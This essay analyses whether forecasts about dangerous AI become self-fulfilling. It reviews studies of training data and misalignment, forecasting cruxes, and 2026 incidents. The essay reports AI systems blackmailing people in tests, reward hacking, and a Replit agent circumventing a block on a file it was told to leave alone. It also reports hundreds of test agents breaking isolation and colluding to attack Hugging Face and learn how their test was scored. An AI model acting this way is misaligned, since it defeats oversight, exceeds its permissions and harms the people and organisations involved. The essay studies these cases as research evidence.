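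Anthropic concluded that Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in testing mostly because of a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test Claude acts on its own and can send emails. Anthropic ran a smaller version of its post-training on a smaller model and found that misalignment fell slightly and then leveled off. If post-training had been teaching the model to blackmail people, misalignment should have risen.

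In a related test, where the AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had tied good behavior to a character named Claude, and that under another name the model relied more on what it had learned about AIs in general. But it still behaved badly quite often when the AI was called Claude.

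Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change what the model had learned about AIs. They generated stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. They trained a model on these stories, then gave it some ordinary chat training. The stories were not about blackmail or similar behavior. Training on a fairly small set of 14 million tokens significantly reduced misalignment. A larger set, which combined documents about the constitution with positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. About 12,000 of the stories portrayed AI characters with a kind of good mental health, who took criticism calmly and set sensible boundaries. Many of these stories described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user.

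These experiments show that text about well-behaved AI can make a model behave better, but not that text about evil AI made Claude behave badly, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. To establish the cause, Anthropic would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes stories of evil AI, and give both the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues did something similar with small models and quiz questions, but nobody seems to have done it with a model capable of blackmail.

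Kutasov and colleagues say only that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They think Claude treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story, and the test included a threat, a secret and a deadline. Novels and newspapers contain many people who use a secret to save their jobs, so a model might continue such a story with blackmail even if it had never read about an evil robot. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) nevertheless presents the cause as established, reporting that Anthropic had "traced" the behavior to science fiction. Even if science fiction was the cause, that doesn't tell us whether sober forecasts have the same effect.

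Other remedies besides stories also worked. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced its average misconduct rate across three tests from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas worked at least as well, with far less text. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, but Anthropic changed so much else in its training that the improvement can't be credited to the stories alone.

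### The forecasters' defense

The AI Futures Project has an interest in this question because its scenario *AI 2027* describes in detail how an AI might deceive its makers. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining, that one more text about dangerous AI makes very little difference, and that developers can filter out such text if it proves harmful.

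For the first point, they cite Claude 4, which mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It even seemed to share its makers' interest in animal welfare, an interest most people who write on the internet lack. When it misbehaved, for example by flattering users, the cause was usually something developers had rewarded in post-training.

This is good evidence about everyday conversation, but the Claude 4 family also includes the model that blackmailed Kyle in up to 96 percent of trials. A reader who commented on the post had suggested an explanation close to Anthropic's, that a model falls back on characters from pretraining once it is far enough outside the situations that post-training covered. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, identical post-training left a 25-point gap between the ordinary model and the one that had trained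 on good stories. Post-training probably matters more in the situations it covers, but pretraining still matters in those it doesn't. Those uncovered situations are important for catastrophic risk, because developers are unlikely to have trained a very powerful system on the exact situation in which it could take control.

The group also expects post-training to become more important as companies use more reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for solving hard problems may learn to pursue success by any means, regardless of what was in its training data about robots. The group cites an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to edit the file for it.

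Nobody has settled whether stories would still matter after much more training of this kind. A reader raised the same question on the LessWrong copy of *The persona selection model*. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks they used were designed to make models harmless. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. If the AI Futures Project is right, neither pessimistic forecasts nor stories about good AI will have much effect as training data.

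The group's members also discuss the experiment they consider the clearest example of self-fulfilling misalignment, which Hu, Wright and colleagues reported in 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. The researchers trained models on invented documents about whether Claude engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. The documents discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. Models cheated more after training on documents that described Claude as a cheat, and less after training on documents that described it as honest.

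The AI Futures Project replies that the researchers added these documents in a separate stage after pretraining, which gives them more weight than pages scattered through the web, and that later training on the model's behavior removed most of the effect. Tice and colleagues mixed their documents into pretraining and still changed the resulting model, which partly answers the first objection. The second objection is stronger, though the AI Futures Project admits that a slight increase in cheating remained after one type of later training. Hu and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

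The drop-in-the-ocean argument holds up well for a single forecast. Tice and colleagues used about 7.4 million documents about misbehaving AI to raise the rate of misaligned choices by six points, or less than a millionth of a point per document. Even if *AI 2027* had inspired 10,000 summaries, reviews and rebuttals with the same average effect, they would have raised the rate by less than a hundredth of a point. Effects may not add up so evenly, however. An expert consulted by the AI Futures Project was more worried about texts that describe a particular AI model by name, because a later version might identify with it. Hu and colleagues' documents described a model by name.

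Critics can reply that they object to all the writing about dangerous AI taken together. Thousands of people have written about AI turning on its makers, and judging by the filtered model in Tice and colleagues' experiment, everything people have written about AI seems to have a noticeable combined effect. So an individual forecaster has little reason to feel responsible, but a company that trains on all of this text without checking its effects is taking a risk.

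### How long the effects last

Good stories are a reliable remedy only if their effect survives everything developers do to a model afterward. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that it may not. They trained an existing model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model then scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animal compassion.

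The effect of Tice and colleagues' good stories survived far more post-training than that, probably in part because they used over 5 billion tokens of stories, compared with about 5 million. The effect of good text may wear off if only a small amount is added late.

The timing of the added text may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Tice and colleagues found that adding good stories only in the last 1 percent of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the model with late stories chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the other model. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, using models of up to 3 billion parameters. They inserted short comments, in which the future assistant reacts to the text in light of a constitution, into about a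 tenth of the pretraining documents. When the larger model got comments from the start, it made the risky choice in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than when it got them only at the end. Late comments did not help with the dilemmas, though they did make the model better at refusing harmful requests.

The two teams added different kinds of text and used different tests, which may explain the disagreement. Minder and colleagues also found that starting early gave an advantage of only about 4 points in a smaller model with less training, so experiments on small models may underestimate this advantage. The early comments helped with the dilemmas only if post-training used examples written in the same style. If a company's post-training portrayed a different sort of assistant, most of the benefit was lost.

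Pretraining might also affect how far bad behavior spreads once it starts. Researchers have found that a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can begin to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their good stories did not prevent it.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied this spread in a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language. Every problem had two possible answers, one labeled "aligned" and the other "misaligned". The researchers varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining, then trained the model to give aligned answers everywhere. Finally, they retrained it to give misaligned answers to one task on one subject and measured how often it did so on other subjects. For the easiest task, which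 the model had learned well, pretraining made little difference. The misaligned answers spread to between 15 and 18 percent of cases, whether a third or all of the pretraining examples had been misaligned. For the hardest task, the same increase in misaligned examples roughly doubled the spread, from about 7 to 15 percent. But the answers were strings of meaningless symbols, so the experiment didn't test how stories about AI affect models.

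### Silence, filtering or better examples

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Hu and colleagues' results to argue that publishing descriptions of how AI might cause harm could make AI more likely to cause harm in those ways. It asks people who write about AI risk to think about what they post publicly online.

Ending all writing about dangerous AI would be a poor remedy, even if everyone agreed to it. The filtered model in Tice and colleagues' experiment was trained on very little discussion of AI, yet it still chose the misaligned option 31 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on stories about AI behaving well. Ending new writing would achieve less than the filter did, because existing novels, films and essays would still be available as training data. It would also deprive governments and the public of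 warnings and make it harder for researchers to check each other's work.

If people stopped writing about AI risk, examples of AI behaving well could become harder to write. Tice and colleagues based their scenarios on published texts about AI risk. Many of their positive documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so someone has to describe that action first.

The case for keeping some technical details out of training is better. Tice and colleagues cite detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Authors could mark such material for exclusion from training, as the makers of some AI tests already do, but this works only if developers look for the marker.

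Filtering on a larger scale is practical, as the AI Futures Project says, but it seems to add little once a model has good examples. Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered text plus good stories did about as well as the one trained on unfiltered text plus good stories. Minder and colleagues removed documents that a classifier had rated as harmful, but this did not improve choices in their moral dilemmas.

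It is also hard to know which training data to remove. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to predict whether fine-tuning on various sets of examples would cause problems such as deception or flattery. When half the cases were real problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51 percent, both close to chance. The researchers' purpose-built system was right 69.7 percent of the time. When they used its signals to remove suspicious examples from a real set of conversations, the resulting models usually gave better answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in open conversation. This uncertainty is also a reason for caution about Tice and colleagues' results, which rest on two-option questions.

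Companies increasingly train models on text written by other models, and a model can pick up bad behavior from another model's answers even when those answers look harmless. Askin and colleagues trained a model on a misaligned model's answers to harmless questions, after removing any answers that were themselves misaligned. On average, the trained model gave misaligned answers 57.6 percent of the time, up from 6.7 percent. Even training on answers to mathematics problems raised the rate to 25.6 percent. Both models started out as copies of the same model, which may make the transfer easier. A filter that looks for stories about evil AI would not catch this kind of training text.

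Better examples are therefore the most promising of the three remedies. Developers can add them without persuading anyone to stop writing or identifying every harmful document. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, good stories lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, a real loss that developers may be able to reduce. Anthropic has used similar methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Nobody knows whether good examples will keep working in far more capable systems, or after much more reinforcement learning. Someone with bad intentions could also use the same technique to give a model bad values.

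The AI Futures Project has said it is working on another version of its scenario, in which the AIs are unusually well aligned and everything goes well. One hopeful story in the training data would have about as little effect as one bleak forecast, so developers will have to produce very large numbers of hopeful examples themselves.

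## What evidence could tell the possibilities apart?

Researchers can train two copies of a language model on different text and compare them, but they can't compare our world with one that had no forecasts of catastrophe. This makes it harder to find out whether the forecasts are self-fulfilling than whether AI is dangerous, and evidence about one question often doesn't help answer the other. If an AI system resists being shut down, that is evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that anyone's forecast contributed to the resistance. If officials read a frightening forecast and then vote for a crash program, that is evidence that forecasts influence people, but it doesn't show whether the forecast was right about the technology.

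### Looking for evidence that would change both sides' minds

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should persuade them. The two groups disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the project defined narrowly as extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's economy or population tiny for at least a million years.

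Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarized that person's views and suggested "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising.

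The two sides hardly converged. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. One went from 60 to 30 percent partly for this reason, and mentioned a public statement by leading figures in AI. That participant evidently thought warnings were making catastrophe less likely.

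Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarize most of the other's arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics left out the important argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Another reader suggested that the worried side has to rely on theory, as anyone predicting a break with history would, because the historical record favors the skeptics by default. Someone replied that this was probably true, but that an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably weak.

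Small shifts in belief are normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of 29 scholars who had completed 13 of them, found that the most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. In the published version, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs.

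The table shows some of the cruxes from the AI project. The "risk" columns give the median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer turns out to be yes, and if it turns out to be no:

| Question, for 2030 | Chance of yes: worried | Chance of yes: skeptics | Risk if yes / no: worried | Risk if yes / no: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do independent evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
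| Do at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Does the median superforecaster give AI-caused extinction at least a 5% chance? | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Have two major powers been at war for at least a year? | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Has AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events? | 5% | 0.25% | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
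| Have governments enforced a pause in AI development of at least six months? | 5% | 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.1% |

The question about independent evaluators was one of the best for bringing the two sides together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

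One reason is that a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it above 1 percent. Another is that the two sides already agreed about much of what might happen first. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Someone who expects the real danger in the 25th century would predict an uneventful 2030, so seeing one would reassure them very little.

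The most informative near-term question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds (alignment researchers for the worried group, superforecasters for the skeptics). This is reasonable if those people would do so only in response to new evidence, but it leaves open what that evidence would be. Among their other cruxes, skeptics mostly looked for evidence of AI seeking power or doing serious harm, while worried participants cared more about whether researchers were learning to control it.

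### Choosing an indicator

A good indicator has a reasonable chance of happening, and people with competing views give it clearly different probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 percent. A massacre by robots next year might raise her estimate to 90 percent, but if she thinks there is almost no chance of one, she will learn almost nothing if it doesn't happen.

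Popular forecasting questions about AI are often poor indicators of extinction risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and forecasters and turned the events that would change their minds into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters, mostly skeptical, then estimated how much each answer would teach them about the risk of extinction from AI. Among questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting sites. The most informative of the 75 was about large numbers of deaths caused by AI followed by an ineffective response. The forecasters expected its answer to be only about 6 percent as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction.

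An indicator also needs an exact definition. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what it means for AI to evade shutdown. It might mean only that an AI keeps spare copies of itself on rented computers, or it might mean that it can take over well-guarded ones, which would be much harder. Small details can decide whether an event counts. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, but this didn't count as a yes to the institute's question about governments restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

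A single AI-caused disaster that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage would do little to show whether optimists or pessimists are right, because the median LEAP expert and the median superforecaster both already expect one by 2050. The rate at which disasters become rarer as they get larger would be more useful. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 50 people happen once a year. If accidents ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, one that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, will happen roughly once in 16 million years. If they are half as common, it will happen roughly once in 150 years.

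This calculation works better for misuse and accidents than for loss of control, because an AI that behaved well until it could defeat everyone would cause no medium-sized disasters beforehand. Cybercrime forecasts have the same limitation. Experts on the LEAP panel, whose predictions on this are unusually clear, expect Americans to report cybercrime losses of $50 billion to the FBI in 2028 if AI progresses rapidly and $35 billion if it progresses slowly. The actual figure will provide some evidence about how fast AI is improving and how much it helps criminals, but very little about whether AI systems will have the right aims.

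Better evidence on loss of control would come from tracking whether misalignment falls or rises as models become more capable. Optimists expect it to fall, because more capable models understand instructions better and companies have good reasons to fix bad behavior. Pessimists expect at least the dangerous kinds to persist or become harder to see. Results from Anthropic's blackmail test favor the optimists so far, since no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has failed it. But a company can train against a test it knows, and a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. Evaluators should therefore keep some tests secret and check what models do in ordinary work.

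Researchers should count attempts as well as successes. Suppose an older model attempts something unauthorized in 2 percent of its tasks and succeeds half the time, while a newer one attempts it in 1 percent and always succeeds. Counting only successes gives 1 percent for both and hides that the newer model attempts unauthorized actions half as often.

Evaluators could also track how well people catch and correct AI failures. They could record how long a developer takes to notice that its system has done something unauthorized, whether someone else notices first, and whether the same kind of failure happens again after the developer says it has fixed it. If these measures improve as models become more capable, that would support the optimists' claim that people will have several chances to correct mistakes. If detection gets slower while failures get more serious, that would support the pessimists.

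### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of these competing expectations. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking ability. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers.

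The attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

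Pessimists had predicted that an AI trained to get high scores might pursue them by means nobody had approved, that several AIs might work together, and that their developers might find out too late to stop them. The July attack fits all these predictions. It fits less well with the most frightening version of the pessimists' argument, in which a system hides its aims until nobody can stop it. These agents acted while people could still shut them down, though perhaps only because they weren't capable of such planning.

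Optimists also correctly expected that there would be accidents and security failures, especially in new systems with weak safeguards, and that companies would find the problems and respond. The agents had been told to practice hacking in the tests, so a break-in was less surprising than it would have been from an AI writing advertisements. But an optimist who thought developers could rely on keeping agents apart should have been surprised that hundreds of them cooperated.

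Bayes' rule shows how much such an event should change someone's mind. It compares how likely each view made the event, and combines that with how plausible the views were beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that the pessimistic view gave a break-in of this kind an 80 percent chance by now, and the optimistic view gave it 40 percent. Someone who had put a 5 percent chance on the pessimistic view being right would calculate:

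(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 0.04 / 0.42 ≈ 9.5%

Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would move from 50 percent to about 67 percent. The break-in doubles the odds for both people, but they still disagree.

These are probabilities that the pessimistic view is right, not probabilities of catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent under the pessimistic view and 1 percent under the optimistic view, the person who started at 5 percent would raise their overall estimate of that risk from about 2.5 to 3.8 percent. The person who started at 50 percent would raise theirs from 15.5 to about 20 percent.

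The Hugging Face incident and those involving the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure are together somewhat stronger evidence than one incident, but much weaker than four unrelated ones. They all happened in tests with inadequate barriers, and companies probably looked harder for such failures after July. Doubling the odds separately for each of the four would wrongly treat them as independent and raise the 5 percent to 46 percent.

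The 80 and 40 percent are also guesses. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues that our uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and a single number would hide that range. If the optimistic view could have given the break-in a probability anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, the person who started at 5 percent should end up between 5 and 17 percent.

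Forecasts made in advance are more reliable than numbers invented afterward. In 2023 the worried participants gave a 25 percent chance that evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, while the skeptics gave it 1 percent. A break-in alone would not settle that question. But if evaluators do reach that conclusion, someone who had put 5 percent on the worried group's view should raise that estimate to 57 percent. If they don't, the estimate should fall only to 3.8 percent. Undecided people could therefore learn far more from this question than committed members of either side.

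### Why both sides claim the incidents

Pessimists and optimists can both cite the break-ins as support because few of them said beforehand exactly what they expected. Pessimists can point to the coordination between agents, and optimists can point to the limited damage. Both observations are accurate, but neither side can show that the other would have predicted something different.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a related problem that affects even questions written in advance. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried participant may imagine one defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine a minor technical fault that barely meets the definition. They can agree that the answer is yes and still disagree about how alarming it is.

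Serious disasters can also be ambiguous evidence. In forecasts that took about ten minutes, the median worried participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37 percent if AI had already caused two increasingly deadly disasters. On a similar question that allowed about an hour, the median was 17 percent, lower than if no such disasters had happened. This may be because some participants thought about how dangerous the AI must be and others about how strongly governments would react.

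Both sides can also choose measures that suit them. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but companies give it ten times as many tasks, incidents rise fivefold. An optimist can quote the lower rate and a pessimist the higher total. The rate is better evidence about whether alignment methods are improving, while the total matters more for how much danger people face. Agreeing on the measure beforehand would not end the argument, but it would stop both sides from picking the number that supports them.

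### Measuring what a forecast does

To measure whether pessimistic forecasts make AI more dangerous, researchers need to compare people, machines or places that received the forecasts with others that did not. Even perfect evidence about how dangerous AI is would not show whether the forecasts contributed to the danger.

The simplest test is to show a forecast to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. The headline experiment by Hoes and Gilardi did this, and random assignment makes it likely that any large difference between the groups came from the text. A survey at a single public event is weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 percent before the talk to 70 percent after it, and people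 who knew less about the subject tended to change their views more. But they had chosen to attend, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments rather than from wanting to agree with the speaker. The question's wording also excluded anything people might do to reduce the danger.

Such experiments could also follow participants for a year to see whether they donate, contact a legislator or take a job at an AI company. But they still couldn't show much about the people whose reactions matter most, the few dozen executives and officials who decide how fast the leading companies build AI. That is too few people for a reliable experiment, and nearly all of them have already heard the forecasts.

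Experiments on AI systems avoid some of these problems, because researchers can control all the text a model is given. Comparing models trained with and without stories about dangerous AI can show whether those stories change a model's answers. But this wouldn't establish whether a much more capable model would cause a catastrophe, or how forecasts affect people.

To test the effect of publication, forecasters could write predictions about many small events, such as whether a company will postpone a model or a state will pass an AI law. They would toss a coin to decide which forecasts to publish and which to keep sealed. If the predicted events happen more often when the forecasts are public, the forecasts are probably self-fulfilling. However, the test would reliably detect only large effects. If 30 of 100 published forecasts and 20 of 100 sealed ones came true, the difference could easily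 be chance. Sealing a forecast also does little to keep an idea from the public if dozens of other people are publishing it, and it would be hard to justify sealing a warning that might save lives.

Comparing countries or companies is more realistic. Suppose a bestselling book about AI risk comes out in one language two years before another. Researchers could check whether spending on AI safety, or support for an AI race, grew faster in the countries that got the book first. Comparing growth rather than levels helps to remove differences that existed before the book came out. But publishers may translate the book first where people are already worried or where AI companies are growing, and those countries might have changed faster anyway. News and AI systems also cross borders, so the book could affect countries where it isn't out yet.

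Researchers could also ask forecasters for two probabilities, one assuming that a particular warning is published and one assuming that it is not. This takes little effort and would at least show how influential forecasters think warnings are. But it wouldn't measure how influential warnings actually are, and the answers are easy to misread. In the 2023 project, the median worried participant put the risk at 9 percent if governments enforced a six-month pause and about 22 percent if they didn't. Most of that difference might come from other features of a world in which governments can agree on a pause, rather than from the pause itself.

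Rosenberg and colleagues discuss this problem and think most of their participants considered everything the event would imply about the world. Forecasts about the effect of publishing a warning have the same problem. If scientists tend to publish dire warnings when they find dire evidence, forecasters should expect more danger when a warning has been published, even if the warning reduces the danger. They could avoid this by assuming that a coin toss decided whether the warning was published.

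None of these designs can measure how much forecasts change the chance of a global catastrophe, because there is only one world and people in it have already heard the forecasts. If forecasts raised the chance from 10 to 12 percent, researchers would need nearly 4,000 worlds with the forecasts and as many without to detect the difference reliably. They can measure whether a forecast changes beliefs, spending or laws, but they have to rely on theory to estimate how those changes affect the chance of catastrophe. For example, a company that hires more staff because of a warning might use them to build AI faster or to make it safer, and researchers would need more evidence to find out which effect is larger.

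### Promising in advance to reconsider

People may find it easier to agree on what an event would mean before it happens than afterward. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that people worried about AI seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same as it did in 2025. The post says AI poses a real problem, but suggests that some of the fear comes from private distress, and that frightening people for two decades has exhausted them without clearly helping. It compares the proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if its price falls to a certain level.

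The first reply was that most people who expect powerful AI soon consider 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a calm 2028 would contradict few of their forecasts. Bayes' rule supports this objection. If pessimists had given only a 5 percent chance of catastrophe before 2028, its absence would be almost as likely on their view as on the optimists'. The test is also vague. Someone could already argue that the situation no longer feels like 2025, given the break-ins and the companies' own calls to slow down, while someone else could say that daily life has hardly changed.

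A better promise would name a later date, a measurement and the size of the change. A pessimist might promise to halve their P(doom) if, by the end of 2030, AI agents are doing month-long projects unaided and independent evaluators find that unauthorized behavior has fallen by 90 percent. The conditional forecasts from 2023 are already promises like this. The median skeptic said the risk would be 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent if evaluators found the three dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their estimates as much as they said they would.

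Optimists should make equivalent promises. An optimist might promise to support mandatory outside approval of new models if tests show that misalignment has risen for two generations in a row, or if another group of agents attacks a real company and their developer takes more than a day to notice. People who refuse to give a P(doom), such as Narayanan and Kapoor, could still make a promise about policy. Anyone on either side who can't name an observation that would change their mind gives others little reason to treat their view as a forecast.

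A public record of all such promises, including those that turn out badly for the people who made them, would help. Harford describes how Roger Babson, an early 20th-century economic forecaster, built his reputation by heavily advertising his successes, although his methods did not work especially well.

The 2028 post also acknowledges that *AI 2027* may affect the events it predicts. If the scenario doesn't come true, its defenders could say that the warning worked, which raises the post's question of how anyone could distinguish this from a forecast that was wrong from the start. Pessimists could address this by listing in advance the precautions they think would prevent a catastrophe. If AI became far more capable and no serious harm followed even though nobody took those precautions, they couldn't credit the warning. If companies delayed dangerous systems or evaluators caught a fault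 that could have killed many people, they would have a real case that the warning helped. Companies have already made short delays, so a 2028 without serious harm would leave some room for both explanations.
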